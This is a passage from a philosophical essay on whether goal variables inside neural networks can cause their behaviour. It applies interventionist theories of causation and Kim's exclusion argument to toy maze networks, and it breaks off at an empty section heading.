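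Their example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. To allow for incompetent mice as well as competent ones, they consider every level of success that a mouse could have. For each level, they construct the most random behaviour that achieves it. They then find which of these behaviours best predicts the real mouse and compare it with random guessing. In symbols, the goal-directedness of a single decision is

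the maximum over models m of the average of log m(move | situation) − log(1/n),

where n is the number of available moves and the average is over what the mouse really does. Here the best model moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms, its average is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. So would a mouse that always ran away from it, since the measure doesn't distinguish seeking an outcome from avoiding it.

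The calculation uses only the mouse's moves and their consequences, so nobody could give the mouse a score of 0.69 while letting it wander at random. If having the goal of getting cheese just means having a high score, the goal can't explain why the mouse goes to the cheese. As an extreme case, MacDermott and colleagues note that any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly the outputs it produces. A language model might "aim" at its own text in this sense, but that aim couldn't explain the text, because the aim is defined by the text.

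MacDermott and colleagues can accept this objection. They recommend treating the score as evidence of goal-directedness, just as a high temperature reading is evidence of a fever but doesn't cause its symptoms. They also warn that a low score may only mean that researchers measured the wrong variables. The objection applies to people who think that having a goal is just behaving in a predictable, goal-like way.

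### Defining a goal so that it can be a cause

The simplest answer to the objection is to identify the goal with its core realiser, which in the maze network is the state in which h1 + h2 is at least 1. If an experimenter cut every connection from h1 and h2 to the later layers, G could still be A while the network wandered aimlessly. The state's effects on behaviour are not part of what the state is, though researchers may well have found it by those effects. Similarly, a short circuit is distinct from the fire it caused, even if an investigator refers to it as "the cause of the fire".

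This answer implies that a network with those connections cut would still count as having goal A, which sounds odd, and that two networks that pursued A by different internal means would not share a goal. The second implication is a serious problem for functionalists, who want to say that humans and octopuses can have the same kind of pain. It matters much less for explaining why a particular trained network turned left. One can still call the state a "goal" because of the role it normally plays, without making that role part of the cause.

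There is also good reason not to count the whole role as the cause, since part of it may make no difference to the behaviour. Rellihan imagines a case in which either tissue damage or existential angst can cause pain. Cutting the unused connection from angst to the C-fibres would change the total realiser, but someone with a burnt hand would still pull it away. Similarly, a maze network might take its target from either a coloured square or a written instruction. When it is following the square, disabling the connection from the instruction changes the role that G can play but not the network's next move.

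Researchers could instead define a goal by its role but leave the behaviour to be explained out of the definition. For example, they might define a target variable by the coloured square that sets it and by its effect on the network's first move, then ask whether the same variable makes the network take a long detour when a wall blocks the direct route. The definition does not settle that question, so the variable could turn out to cause the detour. It could not explain the first move, because its effect on that move is part of the definition.

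The way experimenters find their variables can introduce a similar circularity. Distributed alignment search, for example, selects a direction for its effect on the output, so success on the training mazes is poor evidence that a goal caused the behaviour there. A better test uses new mazes and kinds of behaviour that were not used in the search.

A goal might also be a disposition across many mazes that explains a single move. Suppose that "has goal A" means reaching A in at least 900 out of 1,000 mazes. A network could do this and still turn the wrong way in maze 17, so the disposition and that move are independently fixable. A model containing the disposition and the moves in all 1,000 mazes would fail the test, as the model with total cholesterol did. But independent fixability is only a necessary condition for causation. An experimenter could keep the network away from A in the other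 999 mazes by overwriting its output, and this would not change its move in maze 17. The network's record helps to predict that move because the same weights produce both, much as atmospheric pressure produces both the barometer reading and the storm.

The disposition seems to concern what the network would do if left alone, so overwriting its output doesn't change it. Changing the disposition then requires changing whatever inside the network is responsible for it, which makes the proposal a version of identifying the goal with its core realiser. A goal in that sense can cause behaviour, but researchers have to find the internal state and can't infer it from the behaviour alone.

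### Agents as systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, are also inspired by Dennett, but they define an agent in terms of interventions. They call a system an agent if it would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions influenced the world differently.

In their example, a mouse stands on an icy square between two others. It chooses a side and reaches it with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the mouse the cheese 70 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left gets it 30 per cent of the time. Suppose the experimenters put the cheese on the right only 10 per cent of the time and give the mouse a chance to learn this. If the mouse is an agent that wants cheese, it will switch to choosing left. It should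 also switch if the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips to the side it didn't choose.

Kenton and colleagues call the slipperiness of the ice, the placement of the cheese and the mouse's policy *mechanism variables*, because each determines how another variable depends on its causes. Experimenters can separate ends from means by changing these variables in combination. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to how slippery the ice is. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

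The test excludes things that produce a good outcome by accident. A rock may be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. An ordinary thermostat also fails, because it wouldn't adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. A system that includes the thermostat's designers passes, since they would have built the thermostat differently had they known about the change. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues say that a trained policy with fixed weights is generally not an agent, whereas the training process that produced it is.

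This definition avoids the circularity of the predictive one. Experimenters could in principle combine any degree of slipperiness with any policy, so the two are independently fixable and the first can cause the second. But the cause is how the world responds to the system's actions, and the test does not intervene on anything inside the system. A network might therefore pass it without containing anything like G. The maze network with fixed weights would fail it even though G controls its moves. If someone swapped the effects of its "left" and "right" outputs, it would still output "left" whenever A was on the left, and would move away from A.

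Some networks adapt without changing their weights. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) make the definition a matter of degree, and say that language models adapt in a limited way because they adjust their responses to the conversation so far. The phrase "generally not an agent" therefore allows for exceptions among current systems.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition depends on which variables someone chooses to label as mechanisms. The same mouse model contains an agent only if one labels certain variables this way. But they also suggest that intervening on a system's surroundings might distinguish its true goals from ones that merely fit its behaviour in familiar conditions. Such interventions help to show whether the behaviour is for the sake of an outcome, while intervening on the network helps to show which internal state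 is responsible.

### The values a goal can take

According to Woodward, only variables can be causes, and a causal claim is unclear until one specifies its variables. "The goal caused the left turn" has to mean something like "the network turned left because its target was A rather than B". The imaginary network has exactly two possible targets, but the alternatives to a real goal aren't specified in advance.

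Adding a condition to any goal produces a narrower one, and it is hard to say which of the two a system has. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) call this the problem of granularity. A tennis player might aim to win a match, to win it by a certain margin, or to win it within a certain time. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Partly for this reason, Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement only indicates how well a formal model fits the system.

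This difficulty arose in an experiment by MacDermott and colleagues, who computed the best policy for an agent rewarded for standing on any of several goal squares in a small grid world. With four goal squares, the policy scored 18.9 for goal-directedness towards the reward its designers had specified, and 35.4 towards the utility function that a search procedure found to fit the behaviour best. The agent headed for the nearest goal squares, so its behaviour fitted a narrower goal than the one the designers had given it.

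Independent fixability helps with part of the problem. Woodward borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis, who denied that saying hello could cause saying hello loudly. Nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello, so these are not distinct variables. Likewise, aiming to win and aiming to win by a wide margin should not appear in a model as rival causes. They can be values of one variable, such as "aims to lose", "aims only to win" and "aims to win by a wide margin", as long as the experimenter can say what would distinguish them.

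Someone still has to choose the values of G, just as someone has to decide whether to record temperatures in whole degrees or tenths. This doesn't make the causal question subjective, because once an experimenter has distinguished A from B, the experimenter doesn't decide whether changing the target from one to the other redirects the network. But the finding applies only to the contrast tested. If target A is always red, changing G to A might make the network seek A or seek red things, and only a test in a maze where A is another colour can show which.

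Rajcic and Søgaard raise a related worry, that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse might learn to look for cheese while being aware only of looking for something yellow. The experimenter should describe the internal variable by what it controls. If changing the variable sends the mouse to yellow objects whether or not they are cheese, "yellow" is the better name for its value. The people who trained the mouse may still have good reason to say it is looking for cheese, since that is what it usually finds, but that description depends on its surroundings as well as on the mouse.

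### A failed search for goals in the weights

Rajcic and Søgaard also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to separate points drawn from two bell-shaped distributions, with a different pair for each task. They made sure that a linear network could solve both. They then used probes to try to identify, from each network's raw weights, which task it had learned. Neither linear nor non-linear probes did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the design of the probes might explain this result, but they think the reason is that networks do not encode goals directly. They argue that so many different settings of the weights can serve the same goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

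That conclusion is too strong. Anyone who has a network's weights can run it on points from both tasks. If the tasks require different dividing lines, the network's errors should show which one it learned, so the weights contain the information even though the probes failed to extract it. If the same line works for both tasks, the networks may not differ in behaviour, and a difference in goals would then have nothing to explain. Raw weights are also an awkward input for a probe. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the order of the weights but not what the network computes.

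The experiment also used probes to test whether many separately trained networks share a code, which is a different question from the one about causes. Each network could have its own goal variable, realised in its own way, without sharing a code with the others. A target that changes from maze to maze would show up in the activations, since the weights stay the same. A network that sorts points into two groups is not obviously steering towards an outcome, so its training task may not be a goal in the relevant sense.

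The result is evidence against a general-purpose detector that reads goals off raw weights, at least with probes this simple. It provides little evidence about whether a goal causes a given network's behaviour, because Rajcic and Søgaard did not intervene on the networks. A probe can detect a variable that has no effect on behaviour and miss one that controls everything the network does. To find evidence against a goal variable in a particular network, researchers would have to edit the most promising candidates and fail to redirect the network's behaviour. Even then, the evidence would count only against those candidates.

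## Whether the network's low-level workings leave the goal nothing to cause

G is distinct from the network's next move, so G could cause it. But h1 and h2, together with the units that represent the layout, already determine the move, which may leave nothing for G to cause. This is the exclusion problem. Its best-known version, about minds and brains, comes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim.

### Kim's argument

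Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, argues against non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend entirely on physical ones without being identical to them. Kim doesn't want to conclude that minds do nothing, since he thinks human agency and knowledge both require mental causes. He wants to show that non-reductive physicalists can't have them. With activations in place of physical states and G in place of a mental one, the premises are:

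- **Supervenience.** G cannot differ unless the activations differ.
- **Distinctness.** G's being A is not the same thing as the activations' having the values they have.
- **Closure.** If a move has a cause at some stage of the calculation, it has a cause among the activations at that stage.
- **Exclusion.** If an event has a sufficient cause at a given time, nothing else at that time causes it, except in genuine cases of overdetermination.
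- **No overdetermination.** G and the activations are not like two bullets that hit a victim's heart at the same moment.

Baltimore (2010), in *Defending the Piggyback Principle against Shapiro and Sober's Empirical Approach*, lays out the argument in steps, which can be applied to the maze. Suppose that G's having the value A causes a left turn. On this run the activations are 0.3 and 0.8, which is enough to give G the value A, so they cause the turn too. By distinctness, the turn now has two causes. By the last two premises, only one of them can be a cause, and by closure it must be the activations. So G doesn't cause the turn.

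Anyone with the code can check closure for a network by calculating the move from one layer's activations, though people can doubt it for brains. Denying closure may not help, because one version of Kim's argument reaches its contradiction before using it, as Marras and Yli-Vakkuri point out in *The "Supervenience Argument"*. They also explain why overdetermination is hard to defend here. Two causes overdetermine an effect only if each could have occurred without the other, and the activations can't be 0.3 and 0.8 without G being A.

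Marras and Yli-Vakkuri think the weak point is an unstated assumption behind distinctness, that different properties always make different events. Having target A is a different property from having activations of 0.3 and 0.8, because other pairs also give A. But the network's having target A and its having those activations may still have been a single event on this run. Kim needs the assumption to rule this out, and Marras and Yli-Vakkuri argue that relying on it begs the question against the non-reductive physicalist.

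The argument also applies to more than goals. An activation is a number that a chip stores as a pattern of voltages, and different chips can store the same number in different ways. If we replace G with h1 and the activations with the voltages, the same steps show that h1 doesn't cause the turn either. Baumgartner notes in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* that philosophers have extended the argument from minds to higher-level properties of every kind. This is a problem for a critic who says that the units cause the turn and the goal doesn't, though it doesn't refute Kim.

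### What an experimenter should hold fixed

The first interventionist reply came from Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober in 2007. According to Baltimore, they modeled good causal reasoning on an experiment by the biologist August Weismann, who cut off the tails of newborn mice to see whether their offspring would have shorter tails. The offspring's tails stayed as long as ever, generation after generation, which was evidence that losing a tail does not affect the genes a parent passes on. Weismann held the parents' genes fixed because they affect both the parents' tails and the offspring's genes. He did not also hold fixed the cells that make up the tail, which would have been impossible while removing it.

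Shapiro and Sober conclude that a test of whether X causes Y should hold fixed the common causes of X and Y, but not X's realisers. In the maze, an experimenter should change G while holding the layout and the coloured square fixed, and see whether the move changes. It is a mistake to ask what effect changing G would have with its realisers, h1 and h2, held fixed. The method doesn't guarantee that every higher-level variable will turn out to be a cause, as Weismann's negative result shows.

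Woodward (2008), in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms*, considers a causal claim ill-defined if it depends on interventions that are impossible for logical or conceptual reasons. Someone who says that G is inert and someone who says that G causes the move should be able to name an intervention for which they predict different results. If they can't, at least one of them has not made a clear claim.

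Baltimore defends Kim by proposing another test. Suppose a paint makes people anxious, and we know that its colour contributes. To find out whether its smell contributes too, we can put glass in front of the paint, which blocks the smell without removing it. Similarly, one could ask what would happen if something blocked G's influence on the move but not that of h1 and h2.

The maze network's code lists every connection, and there are none from G beyond those from h1 and h2, so the barrier has nothing to block and G adds nothing to what the activations do. Kim's supporters infer that G causes nothing. They rely on what Baltimore calls the piggyback principle, the principle that a property causes nothing if its powers don't go beyond those of its realiser, unless it is identical to the realiser. Shapiro and Sober reject that principle. The two sides disagree about whether a cause has to add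 something to what its realiser does, and no further fact about the wiring will settle that.

### Baumgartner's argument from interventionism itself

Shapiro and Sober believed that they were applying Woodward's theory. Baumgartner showed that the theory, as Woodward stated it in 2003, supports the opposite conclusion. For the maze, the argument runs:

1. If G causes the move, some possible change to G is a proper intervention on it with respect to the move.
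2. A proper intervention must not affect the move by a route that bypasses G.
3. Any change to G also changes h1 or h2, because G supervenes on them.
4. h1 and h2 affect the move. They neither cause G nor result from it, so their route to the move does not pass through G.
5. Any change to G therefore affects the move by a route that bypasses G.
6. So there can be no proper intervention on G, and G does not cause the move.

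This argument assumes less than Kim's, since it works even if activations only make a move more likely and even if many events have several sufficient causes. Baumgartner shows that interventionism does not rule out overdetermination in general. If one nerve cell triggers two others, and either of these is enough to trigger a fourth, an experimenter can keep one of the middle cells silent, vary the other, and so discover that both are causes, but nobody can do the same with G and its activations.

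Independent fixability forbids putting G and its realisers in the same causal model, but this doesn't solve the problem. Leaving out the activations h1 and h2 removes the bypassing route from the model but not from the network, and whether a change counts as an intervention depends on the world. Baumgartner, in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, explains what would go wrong if it depended on the model. If the model left out atmospheric pressure, the experimenter who checks the pressure before setting the barometer would be properly intervening on the dial, which would then count as a cause of storms.

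Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, develop this into what they regard as the strongest version of the argument. They use only models that satisfy independent fixability. One model contains G and the move, another replaces G with the activations, and two more show that the experimenter's edit affects both G and the activations. Each model is acceptable by itself, but together they imply that the edit reaches the move by a route that bypasses G, so it wasn't a proper intervention. Independent fixability is therefore not enough to preserve the goal as a cause, and the definition of an intervention has to change as well.

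### Woodward's amendment

Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. In Baumgartner's reconstruction, the revised theory makes two exemptions for variables related to X by supervenience or definition. An intervention on X may affect Y through them, and an experimenter who tests X need not hold them fixed. The other requirements remain, so an edit that changes G must still leave the layout unchanged.

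Woodward's reason is that experimenters hold other variables fixed to stop them from producing a misleading correlation. In the cholesterol example, it would be absurd to test the effect of total cholesterol while holding both LDL and HDL fixed. Similarly, researchers testing a drug don't try to give it to patients while holding its chemical composition fixed, and nobody concludes from this that the drug is useless. Other philosophers use the example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red. If the pigeon sees something scarlet, we can't take away the redness and leave the scarlet, but the redness still explains the peck.

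With the amendment, copying 0.2 and 0.8 into a run that was heading for B is an intervention on G, and the resulting turn towards A is evidence that G is a cause. But the exemption as worded is too broad for a neural network. Suppose h1 also feeds a later unit that pushes the network left whenever h1 is below 0.25. Copying in 0.2 and 0.8 would trigger this push. If A lay to the left, the network would turn towards it even if the target had no influence, and the exemption would cover this route because it passes through one of G's realisers. Overwriting h2 alone with 0.8 would not trigger the push, since h1 would stay at 0.3. The amendment therefore also needs the condition of conditional irrelevance, which requires that different realisers of the same target lead to the same move.

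### A goal that does nothing

Baumgartner accepts that the amended theory allows higher-level causes, but denies that experiments could provide evidence for them. Suppose an edit changes both G and the activations. On one hypothesis, both affect the move; on the other, only the activations do. The table gives each hypothesis's predictions for a run in which h1 is 0.3, h2 is 0.4 and A lies to the left.

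| Test | Prediction if G also affects the move | Prediction if G is idle |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | right | right |
| Set h2 to 0.5 (sum 0.8, G is B) | right | right |
| Set h2 to 0.8 (sum 1.1, G is A) | left | left |
| Copy in 0.2 and 0.8 (sum 1.0, G is A) | left | left |
| Change G to A and leave h1 and h2 alone | left | right |

Only the last test would distinguish the hypotheses, and nobody can carry it out. Yet the amended theory always favours the first hypothesis. Baumgartner thinks its supporters must either claim that higher-level properties of this kind that cause nothing never exist, which would need an argument, or treat the arrow from G to the move as a drawing convention. But one could just as well adopt a convention of drawing as few arrows as possible, which would leave out the arrow from G.

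He also rejects the analogies with cholesterol and drugs. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its components, and it affects the heart because they do. Researchers likewise assume that a drug's visible properties work through its chemistry, so they have no independent cause to worry about. Non-reductive physicalists believe that mental properties are more than their physical realisers, and many think these properties have their own causal powers. If so, it isn't obvious why the realisers couldn't mislead an experimenter as any other separate cause could.

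This seems right as a criticism of people who want experiments to show that the mind has powers of its own. It is a much weaker objection to G, which, like total cholesterol, is defined by its components. Baumgartner makes the same allowance for general properties and their specific forms. On the account he favours, red is a region in a space whose dimensions are hue, brightness and saturation, and the red of a Coca-Cola can is a point in that region. Red has its effects through its shades, so the shades can't confound a test of red. "G is A" is also a region, containing every pair of activations that sums to at least 1, and the pair 0.3 and 0.8 is a point in it.

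The second hypothesis then doesn't describe anything, because it treats G's being A as something separate that merely accompanies the activations' summing to at least 1, when the two are the same thing. The goal variables that researchers look for in real networks are usually functions of the activations too. Such a goal has no influence beyond that of the activations, but the four-step argument for goals as causes doesn't require any extra influence.

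A strict follower of Kim could still argue that summing to at least 1 and being exactly 0.3 and 0.8 are different properties, and that only the second causes the turn. By the same reasoning, redness would never make the pigeon peck. It is more plausible that the exclusion principle fails for a general state and the specific state that realises it.

In a more useful sense, "idle" also describes a variable that a probe can read from the activations but that no later layer uses. Both versions of interventionism imply that such a variable is not a cause, and experiments can establish this.

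### Loosening or replacing supervenience

Gebharter and Sekatskaya would keep the original idea of an intervention and instead weaken supervenience, so that a physical state makes certain mental states more or less probable without settling which one occurs. In their example, the same physical state goes with one mental state with probability 0.75 and with another with probability 0.25. An intervention could then change the mental state while the physical state stayed the same, which blocks the argument. They acknowledge that closure would be false if the mental state could in this way affect something physical that already had a sufficient physical cause. They suggest that one can either accept this or say that mental states affect only other mental states.

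This doesn't help with a network. With h1 at 0.3 and h2 at 0.4, G is always B. Even if G could vary while every activation stayed the same, the later layers would receive the same numbers and compute the same move, so G would make no difference to the move. A network can seem to fit the proposal if one looks at only part of the realiser. For instance, an h1 of 0.3 leaves the target open because h2 could be 0.4 or 0.8, but the target is fixed once h2 is known too.

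Eronen and Daniel Brooks argued in 2014 that supervenience is the source of the problem, and that philosophers should not have imported it into interventionism. This seems plausible, because we learn very little about how two things are related from knowing only that one supervenes on the other. An immaterial mind that perfectly tracked a brain would also supervene on it, and Gebharter and Sekatskaya observe that the interventionist exclusion argument threatens some dualists for this reason. The rule that defines G is much more informative, because it specifies what having the target consists in. This rule, rather than supervenience, makes it reasonable to exempt h1 and h2 from the usual controls.

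### Whether the goal excludes the activations

List and Menzies reversed the exclusion argument in 2009. On their account, a cause has to make the difference to its effect, as defined by the two conditionals that List now applies to AI. In the run where h1 is 0.3 and h2 is 0.8, the network turns left towards A. If the activations had not had exactly those values, they might have been 0.3 and 0.79, and the network would still have turned left. So the exact pair fails the first conditional, while G passes both. Gebharter and Sekatskaya remark that a mental cause can exclude the physical one on this account.

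That conclusion goes too far for networks. The exact pair of activations fails List and Menzies's test because they treat it as a state that is either present or absent. If we treat h2 as a quantity instead, we can consider lowering it from 0.8 to 0.4, which makes the network turn right, so h2 is a cause of the turn by any interventionist standard. Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, also disagrees with Menzies and List, particularly about the role of proportionality, the idea that a cause should be no more specific than its effect requires. One can take proportionality as a reason to mention G when explaining the turn and still count the activations among its causes.

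List argues more broadly that an accurate low-level account of an AI system's algorithm does not make it incorrect to describe the system as an agent. We can describe a person as a biophysical system when planning surgery, and as someone with beliefs and aims when explaining their vote. Similarly, we can describe a computer in terms of electricity flowing through microchips or in terms of the applications it runs, and software engineers could not do without the second description.

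This answers anyone who thinks the arithmetic shows that talk of goals is false, but it doesn't answer Kim, who can agree that both descriptions are true and still ask which one picks out the cause. To answer Kim, List relies on Campbell's idea of a *control variable*, a variable that systematically changes an outcome when someone changes it. Campbell thinks that human actions have control variables at the psychological level but not at the physical level, where states are too fine-grained. The contrast is less sharp for a network, because an experimenter can control the maze network's target quite systematically by setting h2. The case for G therefore can't depend on the claim that the activations are useless for control.

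### Producing and making a difference

Kim would probably say that interventionists have changed the subject. He takes the problem of mental causation to be about causation as "generation, or effective production and determination", which he considers in many ways stronger than the dependence of one thing on another. If causes must produce their effects, it is natural to think that a single process running through the activations produces the turn, and that any second producer would be superfluous. There is much less reason to expect this competition if causes only have to make a difference to their effects. Both G and h2 can make a difference to the move, as both total cholesterol and LDL can to the heart.

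Production is an awkward notion to apply to networks. Suppose h1 and h2 are both 0, so G is B and the network turns right. These two units then contribute nothing to the totals in the next layer, whatever the weights are. It is hard to see how they could be producing the turn, yet raising h2 to 1 would reverse it. A defender of production could point out that the chip stores a zero as a voltage, like any other number, and could trace the electrical process from there. But then the causes are currents, which rules out the units as causes along with the goal. Woodward (2011), in *Mechanisms revisited*, argues more generally that such mechanical conceptions of causation can't replace difference-making in an account of how mechanisms behave. He thinks information about where and when the differences occur can capture some of the intuitions behind those conceptions.

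Woodward (2015), in *Methodology, ontology, and interventionism*, presents his theory as a contribution to method rather than a set of theses about what causation ultimately is. On this view, the theory is a guide to which causal claims an experiment can support, and Baumgartner's two hypotheses need no further comparison because they predict the same results for every possible experiment. Woodward's position is consistent, but it leaves open whether goals produce behaviour in Kim's sense.

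Kim's supporters can keep the exclusion principle if they restrict it to production, but they must then give up the units as causes along with the goal, or explain why the argument stops at the units. An interventionist who accepts goals as causes must give up the exclusion principle for difference-making, and also the 2003 requirement that an intervention never act through a realiser. Anyone who thinks a network's goal is over and above every pattern in its activations has a harder choice. Closure is very hard to deny for a network, so they would have to reject exclusion, and they could not appeal to the close tie between a total and its parts to do so. No experiment on the network could show that they were right.

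## When the details beneath a goal variable stop mattering

In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, Woodward (2022) allows an intervention on a higher-level variable to also change the lower-level variables that realise it. But many pairs of activations give G the value A. If some of those pairs sent the network left and others sent it right, it would be misleading to say that having target A caused a left turn.

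Conditional irrelevance rules this out. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, defines it for a higher-level variable U, a set of lower-level variables L and an effect E. L is irrelevant to E conditional on U if:

1. some interventions on U change E;
2. some interventions on L change E;
3. once an intervention has fixed U, no further intervention on L that is consistent with U's value changes E.

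In the maze network, U is G, L is the pair h1 and h2, and E is the next move. If f is the function that gives the network's move, the third clause requires that

f(h1, h2, layout) = f(h1′, h2′, layout)

whenever the two pairs of activations give G the same value. Anyone who knows G and the layout can then work out the move without knowing the activations.

Woodward's main example is a gas. A full description needs six numbers for each molecule, three for its position and three for its momentum, or more than 10²⁴ numbers. These numbers matter, because speeding up the molecules raises the pressure. But a vast range of molecular arrangements have the same temperature, and in a container of fixed volume nearly all of them produce the same pressure. Once the temperature is set, the remaining details about the molecules almost never make a difference to the pressure.

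The philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that pecks at anything red works the same way. Changing the target from blue to scarlet makes the pigeon peck, so the exact shade is relevant. But if the target is already red, changing it from scarlet to maroon makes no difference.

Conditional irrelevance is much stronger than multiple realisability, which requires only that different low-level states can give a higher-level variable the same value. G has many realisers no matter how the later layers use h1 and h2, but whether those realisers all have the same effect depends on that use.

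### When the effect depends on how one sets the variable

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a manipulation ambiguous if specifying the variable's new value does not determine the values of its underlying causes. In their version of the cholesterol example, LDL and HDL can each be high or low, and total cholesterol is medium when exactly one of them is high. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 if LDL is the high one and 0.1 if HDL is. So the most we can say about setting total cholesterol to medium is that the probability of heart disease would be either 0.8 or 0.1.

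If researchers give everyone in a trial the same drug, and the drug produces medium total cholesterol in one particular way, they will get a definite result. But they couldn't tell from the trial that another drug could produce the same total and have the opposite effect on the heart.

Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that both ways of having medium cholesterol give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. Setting total cholesterol to medium is still ambiguous, but its effect on heart disease is now determinate. Its effect on other outcomes can remain indeterminate. In the same example, HDL also causes a different disease, and the effect on that disease still depends on how the researchers change the total.

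The same thing can happen in the maze. Suppose a second network also contains h1 and h2, but its next layer gives h2 more weight. The original network heads for A when h1 + h2 is at least 1, and the reweighted one does so when h1 + 1.5 × h2 is at least 1.4. The table shows their moves when A is on the left and B is on the right, with G defined by h1 + h2 for both networks.

| h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | G | Original network | h1 + 1.5 × h2 | Reweighted network |
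|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | A | left | 1.3 | right |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | A | left | 1.65 | left |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | A | left | 1.4 | left |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | B | right | 0.9 | right |

In the original network, 1.0 and 0.2 have the same effect as 0.3 and 0.9. In the reweighted network, the two pairs lead to opposite moves, although G is A and the sum is 1.2 in both cases.

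Whether G still counts as a cause in the reweighted network depends on how strictly we read the interventionist criterion. On a weak reading, G is a cause if *some* intervention that changes it from B to A also changes the move, and copying in 0.2 and 0.8 does this. On a strong reading, *every* such intervention must change the move in the same way, and copying in 1.0 and 0.2 does not change it that way. Woodward sees these as two ways of making causal language more precise, each with its advantages, and generally uses the weak one in *Explanatory autonomy*. But in *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward says that a higher-level variable is a cause only if all or almost all of its realisers have the same effect.

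The strong reading suits goals better, because someone who wants to redirect a network needs to know that changing its target will work. Knowing that one way of changing the target would work and another wouldn't doesn't help much. By this standard, G is not a clean cause of the reweighted network's moves.

An experimenter who always changed G by copying in 0.2 and 0.8 could easily miss the problem, because the reweighted network would turn towards A every time, just as the trial with a single drug would give a consistent result. To catch it, the experimenter can set G to A in several ways, for example by copying activations from many runs in which G is A but h1 and h2 vary widely.

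If realisers of the same value have different effects, the network may still have a goal variable that the experimenter has defined wrongly. Let H be A when h1 + 1.5 × h2 is at least 1.4, and B otherwise. All the realisers of a given value of H have the same effect in the reweighted network, so H meets the condition that G fails. When realisers of the same value have different effects in a real network, researchers have good reason to revise the rule they inferred.

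Revision can go too far, though. If researchers grouped activations by the move they produce in one maze, the grouping would automatically pass the test in that maze. It would be a discovery if the same grouping also predicted the network's moves in mazes with the targets elsewhere, as H would.

### How much the details may matter

Complete conditional irrelevance is a limiting case, and even the gas only approximates it. If every molecule were moving parallel to one wall, the gas would exert no pressure on that wall, whatever its temperature. But the probability of randomly choosing such a state is zero.

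Woodward suggests several ways to relax the requirement that the details be irrelevant. The details might be irrelevant for most low-level states, or for those most likely to occur. They might account for only a small part of the variation in the effect. Or they might matter briefly, until the system settles into a state where they no longer do.

In the reweighted network, if h1 and h2 vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, about 21 per cent of the pairs that make G equal A send the network to B, while only about 1 per cent of the pairs that make G equal B send it to A. But suppose that h2 is at least 0.8 in every normal run where G is A. Then h1 + 1.5 × h2 is at least 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and the network goes to A in all of these runs. So G could predict the network's normal behaviour almost perfectly but be unreliable for predicting what happens after an edit. An experimenter who reports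 that the details hardly matter should therefore say over which range of activations this is true.

Whether the details matter also depends on which effect is being explained. Temperature, pressure and volume are enough to explain much of a gas's behaviour, but explaining how much heat it takes to warm the gas requires quantum mechanics. Similarly, two realisers of target A might send a network to the same destination by different routes of equal length. G could then be a clean cause of the destination, while the next move depended on both G and further details of the activations.

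A higher-level theory can also include some lower-level facts and still be useful. Woodward's *BATTER (MAN)ING FUNDAMENTALISM* (2023) gives the example of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Using them requires a value for the fluid's viscosity, which depends on its molecules, but for many purposes it requires no other molecular detail. An account of a network in terms of its target could likewise require a few facts about the network's units and leave out almost everything else about them.

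Some systems may have no suitable higher-level variables. Woodward cites a model of depression in men that includes genetic risk, low self-esteem, substance abuse and the early loss of a parent. None of these makes the others irrelevant. Woodward also thinks that facts about the brain probably affect many psychological phenomena even when the psychological variables are held fixed, so the best explanations will include both. If thousands of activations still affected where a network went even with any proposed target held fixed, step 2 of the argument for goals as causes would fail for that network.

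### Scattered variables

Woodward doubts that these conditions are enough. A variable might meet them and still consist of widely scattered low-level states, with no higher-level process or instrument that could change or measure it. By contrast, putting a gas in a heat bath changes the motion of all its molecules in a coordinated way. Woodward would like to require this sort of coherence, but admits he doesn't know how to state the requirement precisely.

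G looks coherent because, if we plot h1 against h2, the pairs that make G equal A form a single region on one side of a straight line. If a coloured square in the maze indicates which target the network should pursue, changing the square's colour can move the activations across that line. An incoherent alternative would depend on whether the thousandth decimal place of h1 is even or odd, or would group together thousands of separate patches of activations that happen to have the same effect.

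The requirement is harder to apply to networks than to gases because an experimenter can set a network's activations to any values. An experimenter who has a list of a scattered variable's realisers can therefore set it as easily as G. It seems better to ask whether anything that normally affects the network, such as a different input, changes the variable's value. If nothing does, the variable may describe what the experimenter could make the network do, but it is a poor candidate for the network's normal goal.

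### Choosing the right amount of detail

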